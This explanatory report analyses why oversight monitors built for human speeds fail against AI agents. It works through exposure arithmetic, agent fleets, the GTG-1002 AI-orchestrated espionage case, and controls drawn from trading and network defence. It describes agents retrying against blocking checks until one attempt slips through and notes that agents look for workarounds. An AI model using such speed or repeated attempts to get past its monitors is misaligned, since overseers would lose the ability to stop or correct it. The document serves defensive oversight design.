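# Oversight monitors tuned to human timescales and agents that act in milliseconds

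## How does an agent's speed defeat a monitor built for people?

A runtime monitor watches an automated system while it works, and raises an alert, slows the system or stops it when something looks wrong. Banks run monitors on card payments, exchanges on incoming orders, and companies on their own networks. Many of these monitors have settings based on a human pace, because for a long time the activity they watched came from a person at a keyboard, or from a program that a person had to start and watch.

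AI agents act faster than people do. An agent is software, now usually driven by a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions in a loop. The model reads the state of its task and writes out a next step, other software carries out that step, and the result goes back to the model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an account of hackers who misused the company's model Claude, describes agents as systems that run in loops with "only minimal, occasional human input". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of the European Union's AI Act, likewise calls human oversight of agents "limited or intermittent". If people check on an agent only occasionally, how much it does between checks matters a great deal.

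An action, or step, is one operation that the monitor treats as a unit, such as opening a file, sending an email, placing a trading order or trying to connect to another computer. Cadence is the time between one action and the next. People's cadence varies relatively little. Someone doing office work on a computer may take a consequential action every half minute or so, and hardly anyone manages several a second for long. An engineer could therefore use wall-clock time (seconds and minutes) as a stand-in for the amount of activity. A five-minute setting in the monitor covered about ten actions by a person. The same setting covers 200 actions by an agent that acts every 1.5 seconds, which is close to the measured median of 1.53 seconds discussed in the section on anomaly detectors, and 300,000 by a script doing 1,000 operations a second.

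Monitors also differ in when they check an action. A blocking check must pass before the action takes effect, so the agent has to wait for it. An after-the-fact monitor reviews actions once they have happened, while the agent carries on. A bank uses a blocking check when it declines a card at the till, and after-the-fact monitoring when it phones the customer the next morning about a strange purchase. An agent's speed most directly weakens after-the-fact monitors.

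### Where the clock sits in three safeguards

An anomaly detector compares recent behaviour with normal behaviour and flags a departure. Detectors commonly define "recent" with a window (the last ten minutes, say) or a decay. With decay, the weight of an old event shrinks as 2^(−t/h), where t is the time since the event and h is the half-life, the time in which the weight halves. If the half-life is ten minutes and a person acts every 30 seconds, each action loses about 3.4% of its weight before the next one. If an agent acts every 1.5 seconds, each action loses only about 0.17%. With the same settings, the detector's memory, counted in actions, is therefore twenty times as long for the agent as for the person.

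A rate limit caps the number of actions per unit of time. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation describes a setting that makes the model in Claude Code, its programming agent, answer more quickly, with a limit on how much a customer can use it. When a customer hits the limit, the software drops back to standard speed, waits out a cooldown, and then turns fast mode back on automatically. That limit is presumably there to share out computing capacity, but limits meant to contain harm use the same design, and there the automatic reset matters. A cap of 60 actions a minute, which feels tight to a person, allows 86,400 actions over a day.

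The review window is the time a person has to look at an alert or request and decide. It can't simply be shortened to match the agent's speed, because people need time to notice the alert, open it, work out what the agent was trying to do, and perhaps ask a colleague. A company can hire more reviewers or write clearer alerts, but it can't get a careful human judgement in a tenth of a second.

### How many actions fit into the delay

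Call the number of actions that an agent completes between the first harmful one and the moment it is stopped its exposure. The sum behind it is short. An agent that performs r actions a second and goes on for T seconds performs r × T actions. With an after-the-fact monitor, T has three parts that come one after the other: the monitor has to notice, somebody has to decide, and the decision has to reach the running software. So:

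**exposure = action rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)**

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) divide the delay at the same points in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They propose that AI companies disclose the time from an agent's activity to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to mitigation. They point out that the agents keep working at machine speed until mitigation takes place.

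Pistillo and colleagues infer from public information that staff at AI companies who get an alert about an internal agent are expected either to dismiss it quickly or to pause the agent within 30 minutes. They add that many reviews take substantially longer. The table therefore applies the formula to a 30-minute delay to show the resulting exposure. It also shows the longest total delay that would keep exposure down to ten actions.

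| Who or what is acting | Actions per second | Exposure in 30 minutes | Delay that allows only 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, one action every 30 seconds | 0.03 | 60 | 5 minutes |
| One agent, one action every 1.5 seconds | 0.67 | 1,200 | 15 seconds |
| 300 such agents in parallel | 200 | 360,000 | 0.05 seconds |
| A script, 1,000 operations a second | 1,000 | 1.8 million | 0.01 seconds |

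As the last column shows, a team that can tolerate ten bad actions has five minutes to catch a person, which is feasible with someone on shift, but only fifteen seconds to catch a single agent, about long enough to open the alert. In the bottom two rows, there is too little time for a person to take part in the decision.

Exposure counts actions, so it is a poor measure of damage: an agent may read 1,200 files harmlessly and then do serious harm with one deletion. The formula also assumes that the agent acts at a steady rate. If the rate varies, r should be the average rate over the delay.

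Suppose an agent acts every 1.5 seconds and stopping it takes thirty minutes, with ten for detection, twenty for a person to decide, and an instant stop. The agent takes 1,200 actions in that time. A detector that fires within one second would reduce this to about 800. Improving detection further would be wasted effort, because the remaining actions happen while the person is deciding.

Multiplying the action rate by the time to decide can underestimate exposure, because a higher action rate can also lengthen the time to decide. Suppose that one action in a thousand raises an alert and that a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert. One agent acting every 1.5 seconds produces 2.4 alerts an hour, well within the twelve that a single reviewer can handle. A hundred agents produce 240. Unless the company has twenty reviewers, a queue forms and each alert waits longer than the one before it.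 Pistillo and colleagues make the same point about surges of flags during an incident, when the small team of reviewers cannot grow quickly and the delay lengthens just as the agents are busiest.

### Faster models

How fast an agent acts depends on three things, and the first is how fast its model generates text. This text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The agent cannot take a step until the model has generated the instruction for it, often after hidden reasoning.

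In early November 2026, the *LLM Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, listed most of the leading models at roughly 50 to 140 tokens a second. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran at 50 to 67, depending on how much reasoning the user asked for, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ran at 77 to 94. The two fastest entries were Celeris-1 at 1,581 and Mercury 2.5 at 1,178, though the table gives no intelligence score for either.

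An agent's decision time includes the delay before the model's first token as well as the time it spends writing. Claude Opus 5.5 took more than ten minutes to begin its answer at the highest reasoning setting, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 1.2 seconds on its low setting. At 96 tokens a second, Sonnet would need about another half a second to write a 50-token tool call, for a total of 1.7 seconds. Celeris-1 would begin after 0.58 seconds and finish at about 0.6. These delays come from the firm's own test prompts, so a step in a real task may be quicker or slower, and the tool's running time would add to the total. Still, language-model agents clearly take seconds to decide in most cases, and sometimes minutes, and even the fastest model in the table does not decide in milliseconds.

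Agents are getting faster, at least for customers who pay. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that GPT-5.6 Sol could run at up to 750 tokens a second on specialised hardware, as much as fourteen times the standard speed, in a limited preview for selected customers. At that rate the 50-token instruction takes less than a tenth of a second, and the wait before the first token takes up most of the time between actions. Anthropic offers a speedup of up to 2.5 times on Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Its documentation recommends the faster setting for interactive work and the standard one for long autonomous tasks, where speed matters less than cost. That is mildly reassuring, because the agents that nobody is watching then have the least reason to run fast, but this holds only as long as speed costs extra.

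Agents can also get quicker without any change in writing speed. In simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test in which agents operate a computer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These times don't show whether the newer model acts faster or takes fewer steps, and the difference matters for exposure. If it takes the same number of steps, the time between its actions has nearly halved. If it takes fewer steps, the time between actions may not have changed, and a monitor that counts actions would register only a shorter task. OpenAI also sped up the software that carries out the model's actions, and reported that the new model and software together finished tasks on another benchmark, Mind2Web, 1.9 times as fast as before.

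### Many agents at once

Running agents in parallel multiplies the rate of actions, even if no single agent gets faster. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work inside the company at any one time in August 2026. If each agent acted every 1.5 seconds, the company's monitors would face 20,000 actions a second, or 36 million in half an hour. The real rate is surely lower, because Anthropic has also reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

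More detail is available about the fleet of agents OpenAI used to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026, an internal model proved that the three-dimensional equations can develop a singularity in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives told reporters roughly 10,000 agents had worked on the problem. OpenAI said the effort took about 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and 130 billion tokens of output, in a passage quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog.

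The fleet's 2.7 million messages over 88 hours come to about 8.5 a second, but each agent averaged only about one every twenty minutes, though it may have taken many actions between messages. The fleet produced about 410,000 tokens a second, or about 41 per agent, which is slower than most of the leading models on the public leaderboard. The total was fast without any single agent having to be, so a monitor that looked at the 10,000 agents one by one would have found each of them fairly slow. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that a person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to get through what the agents wrote.

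Fleets of agents also operate outside the laboratories. *Agent Swarm*, from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, coordinates up to 300 sub-agents in parallel and makes over 4,000 tool calls in a task. Moonshot says this finishes a task about 4.5 times as fast as a single agent would. The speedup is much smaller than the number of agents because some parts of a task must wait for others. Exposure, however, depends on how many agents are active at once. While all 300 are busy, they can act up to 300 times as often as one agent, regardless of how much sooner the task finishes.

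### One decision, thousands of operations

The third source of speed is code that the agent writes and runs, which lets it act in milliseconds because it does not have to decide on each operation separately. An agent asked to clean up a customer database may spend ten seconds writing a twenty-line program that goes through every record. The program then runs at the computer's speed, without the model. At 1,000 operations a second, it gets through 500,000 records in a little over eight minutes.

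If the program has a mistake in it, or a purpose it shouldn't have, all 500,000 records are deleted or corrupted well before a thirty-minute delay is up. The program then never reaches the table's ceiling of 1.8 million, because it runs out of records first. This is probably the normal case for fast code. An operator who stops the program after ten minutes saves no more records than one who takes two hours. Fast code can do this kind of damage without a language model, as the trading firm Knight Capital found in 2012. But language models now write such programs on the spot, many times a day, often without a person reading them first.

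This source of speed also makes actions harder to count. A monitor between the model and its tools records one action, the running of the program, while a monitor inside the database records half a million. Both counts are correct, so an agent can look slow in one log and extremely fast in another during the same eight minutes. Anyone setting a limit on "actions" therefore has to specify which log it applies to. The three sources of speed also multiply together. Three hundred sub-agents that each launched one such program would produce 300,000 operations a second, if the database could keep up.

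### Request rates in a real operation

Direct measurements of how fast agents act in harmful use are scarce. The best-known one comes from an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic reported that at its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, at sustained rates of "multiple operations per second".

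When Anthropic first published its summary of the report, on November 13, 2025, the text read "thousands of requests per second". The company corrected it a day later to thousands of requests, often multiple per second. The error changes the exposure by a factor of about a thousand. A thirty-minute delay lets through 5,400 requests at three a second, but would let through 5.4 million at three thousand a second. The higher rate is typical of scripts and would imply something quite different about what the model was doing.

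The corrected figure fits the speeds above fairly well. A single Claude agent deciding every second or two could not sustain several requests a second, but a handful running in parallel could, and the operators ran instances of Claude Code in groups. The report does not give the number of instances or the length of the peak. If we guess that "thousands" of requests means 5,000 and "multiple" requests per second means three, the peak lasted just under 28 minutes, and a defender with a thirty-minute delay would have responded after it ended.

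The report also gives working times for the AI and its human operators. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and the operators for two to ten minutes. In another, the AI worked for two to six hours and the operators for five to twenty minutes. These operators were the attackers' own supervisors, who had good reason to work quickly but still kept a review step. Their review took at most about a sixth as long as the work under review, and possibly less than a hundredth. More recently, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes another state-linked group that increased its speed by using AI to automate its operations.

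### What a blocking check changes

If a blocking check catches the first harmful action, that action never takes effect, and exposure is zero however fast the agent is. But the check delays every action, harmful or not. For an agent that acts every 1.5 seconds, a half-second check raises the interval to 2 seconds and cuts output by a quarter. If a person does the checking, the agent may sit idle for most of the day, and whoever is paying for the agent will want to remove the human check.

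Speed still helps an agent get past a blocking check, because it can make more attempts in the same time. Blocking monitors generally stop individual actions and leave the agent running, as Pistillo and colleagues observe, and agents can and do keep looking for a workaround. Suppose a check misses one harmful attempt in a hundred, and its misses are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99^n, which passes one half at the 69th attempt. A person trying something every 30 seconds would need more than half an hour to make 69 attempts, while an agent trying every 1.5 seconds would need less than two minutes. The independence assumption is crude, and could make the estimated chance too high or too low. A check may catch the same trick every time, or an agent may learn from each refusal what to try next. Stopping the agent after a few refusals would help in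 both cases. Pistillo and colleagues expect more aggressive blocking to reduce speed, which is presumably why companies hesitate to use it.

Programs are also difficult for a blocking check on the agent's tool calls. The check examines the script only once, before it runs. That is the best time to check, because none of the 500,000 operations has happened yet. But what the script will do often depends on data it hasn't read yet, and the check has to allow or refuse the whole script based on twenty lines of code.

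## What happened when trading outran its supervisors?

Financial markets had this problem well before language-model agents existed. By 2010, trading firms' programs were sending orders within milliseconds, while the people responsible for them watched totals on a screen. Investigators have published detailed accounts of two bad days, and regulators have written rules on how fast safeguards must work, sometimes with limits in seconds. Markets are probably the easier case, because the trading programs followed fixed instructions, while an AI agent might look for ways around a control.

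### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker whose trades made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, describes how the firm's router, SMARS, failed. SMARS split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. It should have stopped sending child orders once they had filled the customer's order, but it didn't.

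The router still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares Power Peg had already traded, and nobody retested the function. From then on, Power Peg would send child orders without end if anything switched it on. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on August 1. The code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work.

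When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server started Power Peg for every flagged order that reached it. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders, which resulted in about 4 million completed trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In 74 others, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

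Over 2,700 seconds, that comes to roughly 1,500 executions and $170,000 in losses per second. The average trade was about 100 shares and lost about $115, so a check on order size would probably have passed nearly every order. The problem was the total position, which grew by about $2.5 million a second.

Knight's staff had an early warning. Between 8:01 that morning and the market open, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails, about one every 55 seconds, about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Different orders, meant for trading before the open, had triggered the emails, but the cause was the same incomplete installation. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

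Senior staff noticed the positions building up at the open. Their monitoring tool, PMON, displayed positions only after trades were made. It raised no automatic alerts, did not show the limits that applied, and fell behind when volume was high. The unwanted shares went into an account that held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. While trying to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began running Power Peg as well.

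In the exposure formula, detection accounts for very little of the 45 minutes. Nearly all of the delay came from people trying to decide what to do, and one of their decisions increased the rate of harmful actions.

### What speed caused, and what missing controls caused

Speed explains the size of the loss. A clerk who made the same mistake by hand, with one unwanted trade every 30 seconds, would have made 90 trades in 45 minutes. At a loss of $115 per trade, the total would have been about $10,000. That estimate is probably too high, because Knight's trades moved the market and a clerk's would not have. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's executions made up more than half of the trading volume, and the price moved by more than 10%.

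The missed server, the untested code and the unread emails had nothing to do with speed. An hour and a half was plenty of time for someone to open an email and call a colleague.

An automatic limit could have stopped the router despite its speed. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the total position in the account where the shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. At the average rate, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in under a second. Knight's loss was about 7% of the positions it built up, so a working limit might have kept the loss to around $140,000. That estimate is crude, since the account held other positions and some orders would already have been on their way. But even a $200 million limit would have held the loss to about $14 million.

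The technology for this existed in 2012. The SEC notes that one of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when losses passed a limit. It also suggests a simpler control, comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could fail in a similar way.

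### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

Two years before Knight's failure, US share prices fell steeply one afternoon and recovered within minutes, though no missed server had caused the fall. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, jointly traced it to a large sale of E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. As Euromoney's *Securities trading* summarises their findings, a mutual fund used an algorithm to sell 75,000 of the contracts as a hedge. Buyers were scarce, and high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, passed the contracts back and forth to each other.

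The two commissions reported that the fund's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Volume over a minute reasonably indicates how much selling a market can absorb when most buyers want to hold what they buy. When fast firms trade the same contracts repeatedly, volume rises without any new demand, and such a program sells faster. According to Euromoney, several market participants dispute the finding and say the fund's sale did not cause the crash. The high-frequency firms seem to have traded much as they had on the three days before, so a monitor that compared each firm with its own past would have flagged little.

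The E-mini stopped falling at 1:45:28 p.m. Chicago time, when an automatic safeguard paused the market for five seconds. The price had just dropped 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second. Sales of only 1,100 contracts caused the drop, on a day when traders exchanged 5.7 million. Duffy (2010), executive chairman of CME Group, which runs the market, described the sequence to a Senate subcommittee two weeks later in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*.

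Part of the fall came from stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level. When the price reached 1,062, a stop order for 150 contracts pushed it to 1,060.25, where further stop orders took it to 1,059. Another order for 150 then drove it down to 1,056, which would have triggered more stop orders. CME's software tests whether stop orders like these would carry the price past a threshold, then set at 6 points, and pauses trading if they would.

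During the pause the exchange matched no trades, but traders could enter, change and cancel orders, as long as each new order named a price. The market then reopened with the same kind of auction that starts each trading day (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, *The Flash Crash*, 2017). The price opened at 1,056.75 and rose to 1,097 within three minutes.

No pause in trading an individual share applied across all exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange put Procter & Gamble into a slower trading mode at 1:45:52 and Accenture at 1:46:10, but orders could still go to other exchanges. Procter & Gamble reached its lowest price 83 seconds after its slowdown began, and Accenture reached its lowest 104 seconds after, trading at one cent. Duffy gives 3M as a third example, but by Duffy's own times 3M reached its low almost five minutes before the exchange slowed its trading, so it does not support the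 point.

Duffy had an obvious interest in showing that CME's safeguard worked, and a rebound after a pause doesn't prove that the pause caused it. Still, the contrast with individual shares is fairly good evidence that it did. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the regulators also thought the pause had worked, but that five seconds might be too short if major news set off a fall. The older market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading after a very large drop, weren't triggered because the Dow Jones index fell by just under 10% and the threshold at that time of day was 20%. Since 2013, US exchanges have also had coordinated price bands for individual shares, so that a pause in one share applies on every exchange.

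CME's software ran its test before matching the orders, so nobody had to notice the fall first. Only the restart depended on a timer, which was set to five seconds. That is hardly enough time for a person to form a view of the market, but it was ten times as long as the preceding plunge.

### Crashes shorter than a human reaction

The Flash Crash lasted minutes, long enough for people to watch it happen. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, looked for much shorter events in US share prices from 2006 to 2011. They counted a crash whenever a share's price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell by more than 0.8%, all in under 1.5 seconds, and they defined upward spikes the same way. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or more than a dozen per trading day across all the shares. Two of their examples lasted 25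 milliseconds each.

Shorter events were much more common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as 900 to 1,000. The sizes of events longer than a second fitted a power law, in which large moves are rare but not vanishingly so. Price changes over longer periods usually follow the same pattern. The fit broke down once the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. They point out that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in checkmate, and conclude that below this range the market changes from a mix of people and machines to machines alone.

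They support this with a model of N traders, human or software, who each choose among strategies based on the last m price moves. There are 2^(m+1) distinct strategies, so η = 2^(m+1)/N is the number of strategies per trader. If η is above 1, traders spread out over many strategies, their trades partly cancel, and price swings grow roughly with the square root of N. If η is below 1, many traders share a strategy and unintentionally buy or sell together, and swings grow in proportion to N.

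If 1,000 traders look at the last ten price moves, they have 2,048 strategies, and the formula gives a typical swing of about 23 in the model's units. If they look at only the last three, they have 16 strategies, with about 60 traders on each, and the typical swing is at least 144. Johnson and colleagues argue that a program that must act within milliseconds has to be simple and use little history, which makes this crowding likely.

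The model doesn't produce the figure of 650 milliseconds, though. The researchers supply the link between fast trading and small m themselves, and their price data don't show who made the trades. They acknowledge that other explanations may fit, and that telling them apart may require data on the identity of trades.

One rival explanation concerns how orders reach the market. US shares trade on many exchanges at once, and a trader can use an "intermarket sweep order" to take all the offers on one exchange immediately, without that exchange first checking for better prices elsewhere. A large enough sweep can run through ten prices in a few milliseconds. A single large order, which a person could send, can have a similar effect. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) cites earlier work that traced 60% of such events in 2007 and 2008 to a single large order each.

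Henrichs and colleagues favour thin liquidity as the explanation, meaning too few standing orders to absorb a trade. They collected new events from 2014 and 2021 rather than reanalysing those from 2006–2011, and used nearly the same definition. For each year they studied 100 heavily traded US shares, 81 of them the same in both. They found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Much of the increase came from American Airlines shares, which had 444 events on 28 January 2021, during that month's short squeeze.

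Two of their results suggest that liquidity played a role. The largest price jumps tended to come with small trading volumes, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before the events began. They propose that traders cancel standing orders, which leaves gaps between the remaining prices, and the next ordinary order moves the price across one of these gaps. Most events came just after the main session opened at 9:30 or after it closed at 4:00, when there are fewer standing orders. Their explanation applies whether a person or a program cancelled the orders.

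The evidence on liquidity is stronger, because Henrichs and colleagues could see the gap widening in the data, whereas the all-machine phase is an interpretation of a change in a curve. But their data don't support their further conclusion that the events don't depend on who is trading. They also had no data on traders' identities, and fast programs may be the ones whose cancellations remove liquidity from the market, so the two explanations could both be true.

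The cause of these events matters more to supervisors when they choose what to prevent than when they respond, because the events end within 1.5 seconds by definition. Supervisors also cannot count on prices to recover on their own. Henrichs and colleagues found that a few prices recovered after a single trade, but most were still at or near their extreme immediately after the event.

### Checks on every order

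The most direct remedy is a blocking check on each order, which uses no clock. The SEC had adopted a rule requiring such checks, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, well before Knight's failure. Under the rule, brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer or the firm over pre-set credit or capital limits. The controls must also block orders that appear to be errors because they fall outside set price or size limits, individually or over a short period, or look like duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify compliance every year.

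Most of the rule took effect in July 2011, and Knight's compliance department concluded that the firm complied. Staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets more specific requirements. Trading firms must block orders outside a set price range and orders of unusual value or size, and must limit the number of messages they send to an exchange. They must also count each order towards their limits as soon as they send it, rather than when it executes. This matters because a fast system can have many orders outstanding at once. Knight's position limits for its trading groups did not count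 outstanding orders.

Exchanges add their own checks. CME rejects bids far above the current market and offers far below it, a practice traders call price banding, and it assigns a worst acceptable price to every order that lacks a price limit. These checks catch a single absurd order well but would have done little about Knight's 4 million ordinary-looking trades. Rule 15c3-5 also requires limits on the total because checks on individual orders can miss a problem spread across many of them.

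### Counts, alerts and kill switches

EU firms must also have a throttle that counts repeated executions. Once a trading strategy has run a number of times chosen by the firm, the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. With a limit of 1,000 executions, Knight's router would have stopped after about 0.7 seconds at its average rate, and a router ten times as fast would have stopped at the same count. The manual restart is the main difference from the rate limits described earlier, which reset on their own and would have let the router carry on.

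Exchanges use time-based throttles as well, which cap orders per second. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) obliges them to publish their throttling policies but lets them keep the actual number secret, presumably so that traders can't run just below it. (A later section deals with token buckets, a common way to build such caps.)

Because some problems pass every limit, EU firms must have both the trader in charge and an independent risk team monitor algorithmic trading in real time. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. Exchanges face the same deadline, under a regulation that EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists as in force. At its average rate, Knight would have made about 7,400 executions and lost $850,000 in five seconds. Any of the sub-second crashes would be over before the alert was due.

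The rule sets a five-second limit for detection, which software does, but sets none for the human decision that follows. Firms must take action "as soon as possible" after the alert, which the European Commission says depends on a reasonable level of efficiency and expenditure. At Knight, that decision took up most of the 45 minutes.

Whoever decides to stop trading needs a quick way to do it. EU firms must have a kill switch, which immediately cancels any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange. They must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, since otherwise they could only cancel everything. A kill switch works almost instantly, but a person or program has to decide to use it, and it can't reverse completed trades. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would still have been left with about $1.5 billion of unwanted positions,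 assuming they grew at a steady rate.

The table applies Knight's average rate of 1,500 executions a second to each kind of safeguard.

| Safeguard | What it runs on | Executions before it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade check | Every order | None, if it recognises the bad order |
| Throttle set at 1,000 executions | A count | 1,000 |
| Real-time alert | A clock, up to 5 seconds | 7,400, and more while staff decide |
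| Kill switch after 10 minutes | A person's decision | 900,000 |
| Next-day surveillance | The trading calendar | All 4 million |

### Slowing the market itself

Another approach is to change the market so that the fastest traders have less of an advantage. In autumn 2016 a US exchange, IEX, introduced a "speed bump", a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable that delayed orders by 350 microseconds. Johnson (2017), in *To slow, or not to slow?*, warned that nobody knew how such delays would affect the whole network of exchanges. In one example, late price reports reached the market in bunches a few milliseconds before sudden price moves. Johnson suggested that trading programs reacted to the bunches as if they were a burst of activity, but the example covers only half a second of trading in one share, which is too little to establish that.

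A 350-microsecond speed bump gives supervisors no useful extra time, because a person needs about a second, nearly 3,000 times as long, to notice something and react. The delay also leaves the rate of trading unchanged. If every order arrives 350 microseconds late, orders sent at 1,500 a second still arrive at 1,500 a second, so Knight would have lost just as much.

The economist Eric Budish and colleagues proposed going further with frequent batch auctions, in which exchanges collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. A trader who arrives a microsecond before a rival gains nothing if both orders fall in the same interval, so traders have much less reason to compete on speed. A single auction on the same principle reopened the E-mini after its pause. Batching could also help when liquidity is thin, because a large order would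 meet orders that arrived during the interval as well as those already waiting. But a tenth of a second is still too short for human review, and a faulty program could submit thousands of orders to each auction.

### Surveillance on the following day

Detecting market manipulation requires slower monitoring. In spoofing, for example, a trader places large orders they intend to cancel, to make others believe that demand has changed. Each order may look legitimate and pass every pre-trade check. The pattern appears only when someone compares the cancelled orders with the same trader's trades on the other side of the market, perhaps on many occasions.

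EU firms must run automated surveillance over all their orders and trades, and be able to replay them in fine detail. Alerts must be ready by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process involves manual work. Firms must check each suspicious sign against their other trading and review the system's settings at least once a year, partly to reduce false alarms. The replay depends on accurate timestamps, which fall under separate rules on clock synchronisation.

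A delay of a day is tolerable here because a regulator can still fine or ban a trader months later, and that prospect deters others. Oversight with the same delay would be useless against a runaway router, because penalties don't deter it and it can ruin a firm in a morning.

### What supervisors have found since 2025

The EU rules have applied for years, and the UK kept its own copy after leaving the EU, but firms don't follow them equally well. In August 2025 the UK's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covered ten firms. Most understood their obligations, but compliance varied significantly, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*. Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* lists weaknesses including unclear ownership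 of trade controls, inconsistent testing records and too few resources for surveillance. The FCA required two of the firms to attest formally that they were making progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

EU supervisors looked more closely at pre-trade controls in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had such controls, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust", according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators. The briefing is guidance and does not bind firms, as ESMA (2026) made clear when publishing it in February. ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. A hard block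 rejects the order outright, whereas a person can override a soft one.

ESMA also warns that many small adjustments to an algorithm can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. It adds that trading counts as algorithmic if a program sets an order's price, quantity or timing, even if a trader approves each order before it goes out. The firm must then follow the rules for algorithmic trading in full, including all the automatic controls.

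## What did intrusion detection learn from attacks faster than its operators?

Network defenders have faced fast software since at least 1988, when a self-copying program infected several thousand computers on the early internet. Unlike a faulty trading program, attackers may change their behaviour once they know what the defenders measure.

Much of the early research dealt with port scans. Before attacking a site, intruders often try to connect to many of its addresses to find computers running software they can exploit. A scan does little damage by itself, but it gives defenders an early warning. One research laboratory that blocked scanners automatically reported that attackers usually broke into a machine within a few hours when the blocking failed, but needed days or weeks when it was working.

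### Alarms on X connections in Y seconds

The first scan detectors raised an alarm when one source contacted more than a set number of addresses within a set time. Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, trace this design to the Network Security Monitor of 1990, which had a limit of 15 different addresses. Snort, another detector, defaulted to five addresses within 60 seconds.

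A rule of this kind is a speed limit, which Snort's default sets at one new address every twelve seconds. Slower activity goes unnoticed. Harmless programs can also trigger the rule, since a search engine's crawler may well visit five web servers in a minute. If a site's legitimate software contacts ten addresses a second, X has to be above 600 for a one-minute window to avoid constant false alarms, and the rule then misses a scanner that tries 500 addresses a minute. A longer window catches slower scanners but also gives harmless sources more time to reach X. Any fixed pair of numbers therefore suits only one range of speeds, and Jung and colleagues found that scanners' speeds varied enormously.

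Removing the time window was not enough to fix this. Bro, the detector that both laboratories in the study used, had no window. For common services such as web and email, it counted the addresses that a source had tried and failed to reach, however long that took, and the laboratories had set it to raise an alarm at 20. Every scanner could still try about 20 addresses before the alarm.

### A test that weighs each attempt

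Jung and colleagues wanted to catch scanners after fewer attempts. They noticed that scanners fail far more often than ordinary visitors, because scanners have to guess, while visitors usually follow a name or a link to a server that exists. Their detector, Threshold Random Walk, checks after each observation whether there is enough evidence to decide, a method called sequential hypothesis testing that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1947.

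For each source, the detector keeps a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcomes so far if the source is a scanner, divided by their probability if it is harmless. The ratio starts at 1. Each time the source tries a new address, the detector multiplies the ratio by

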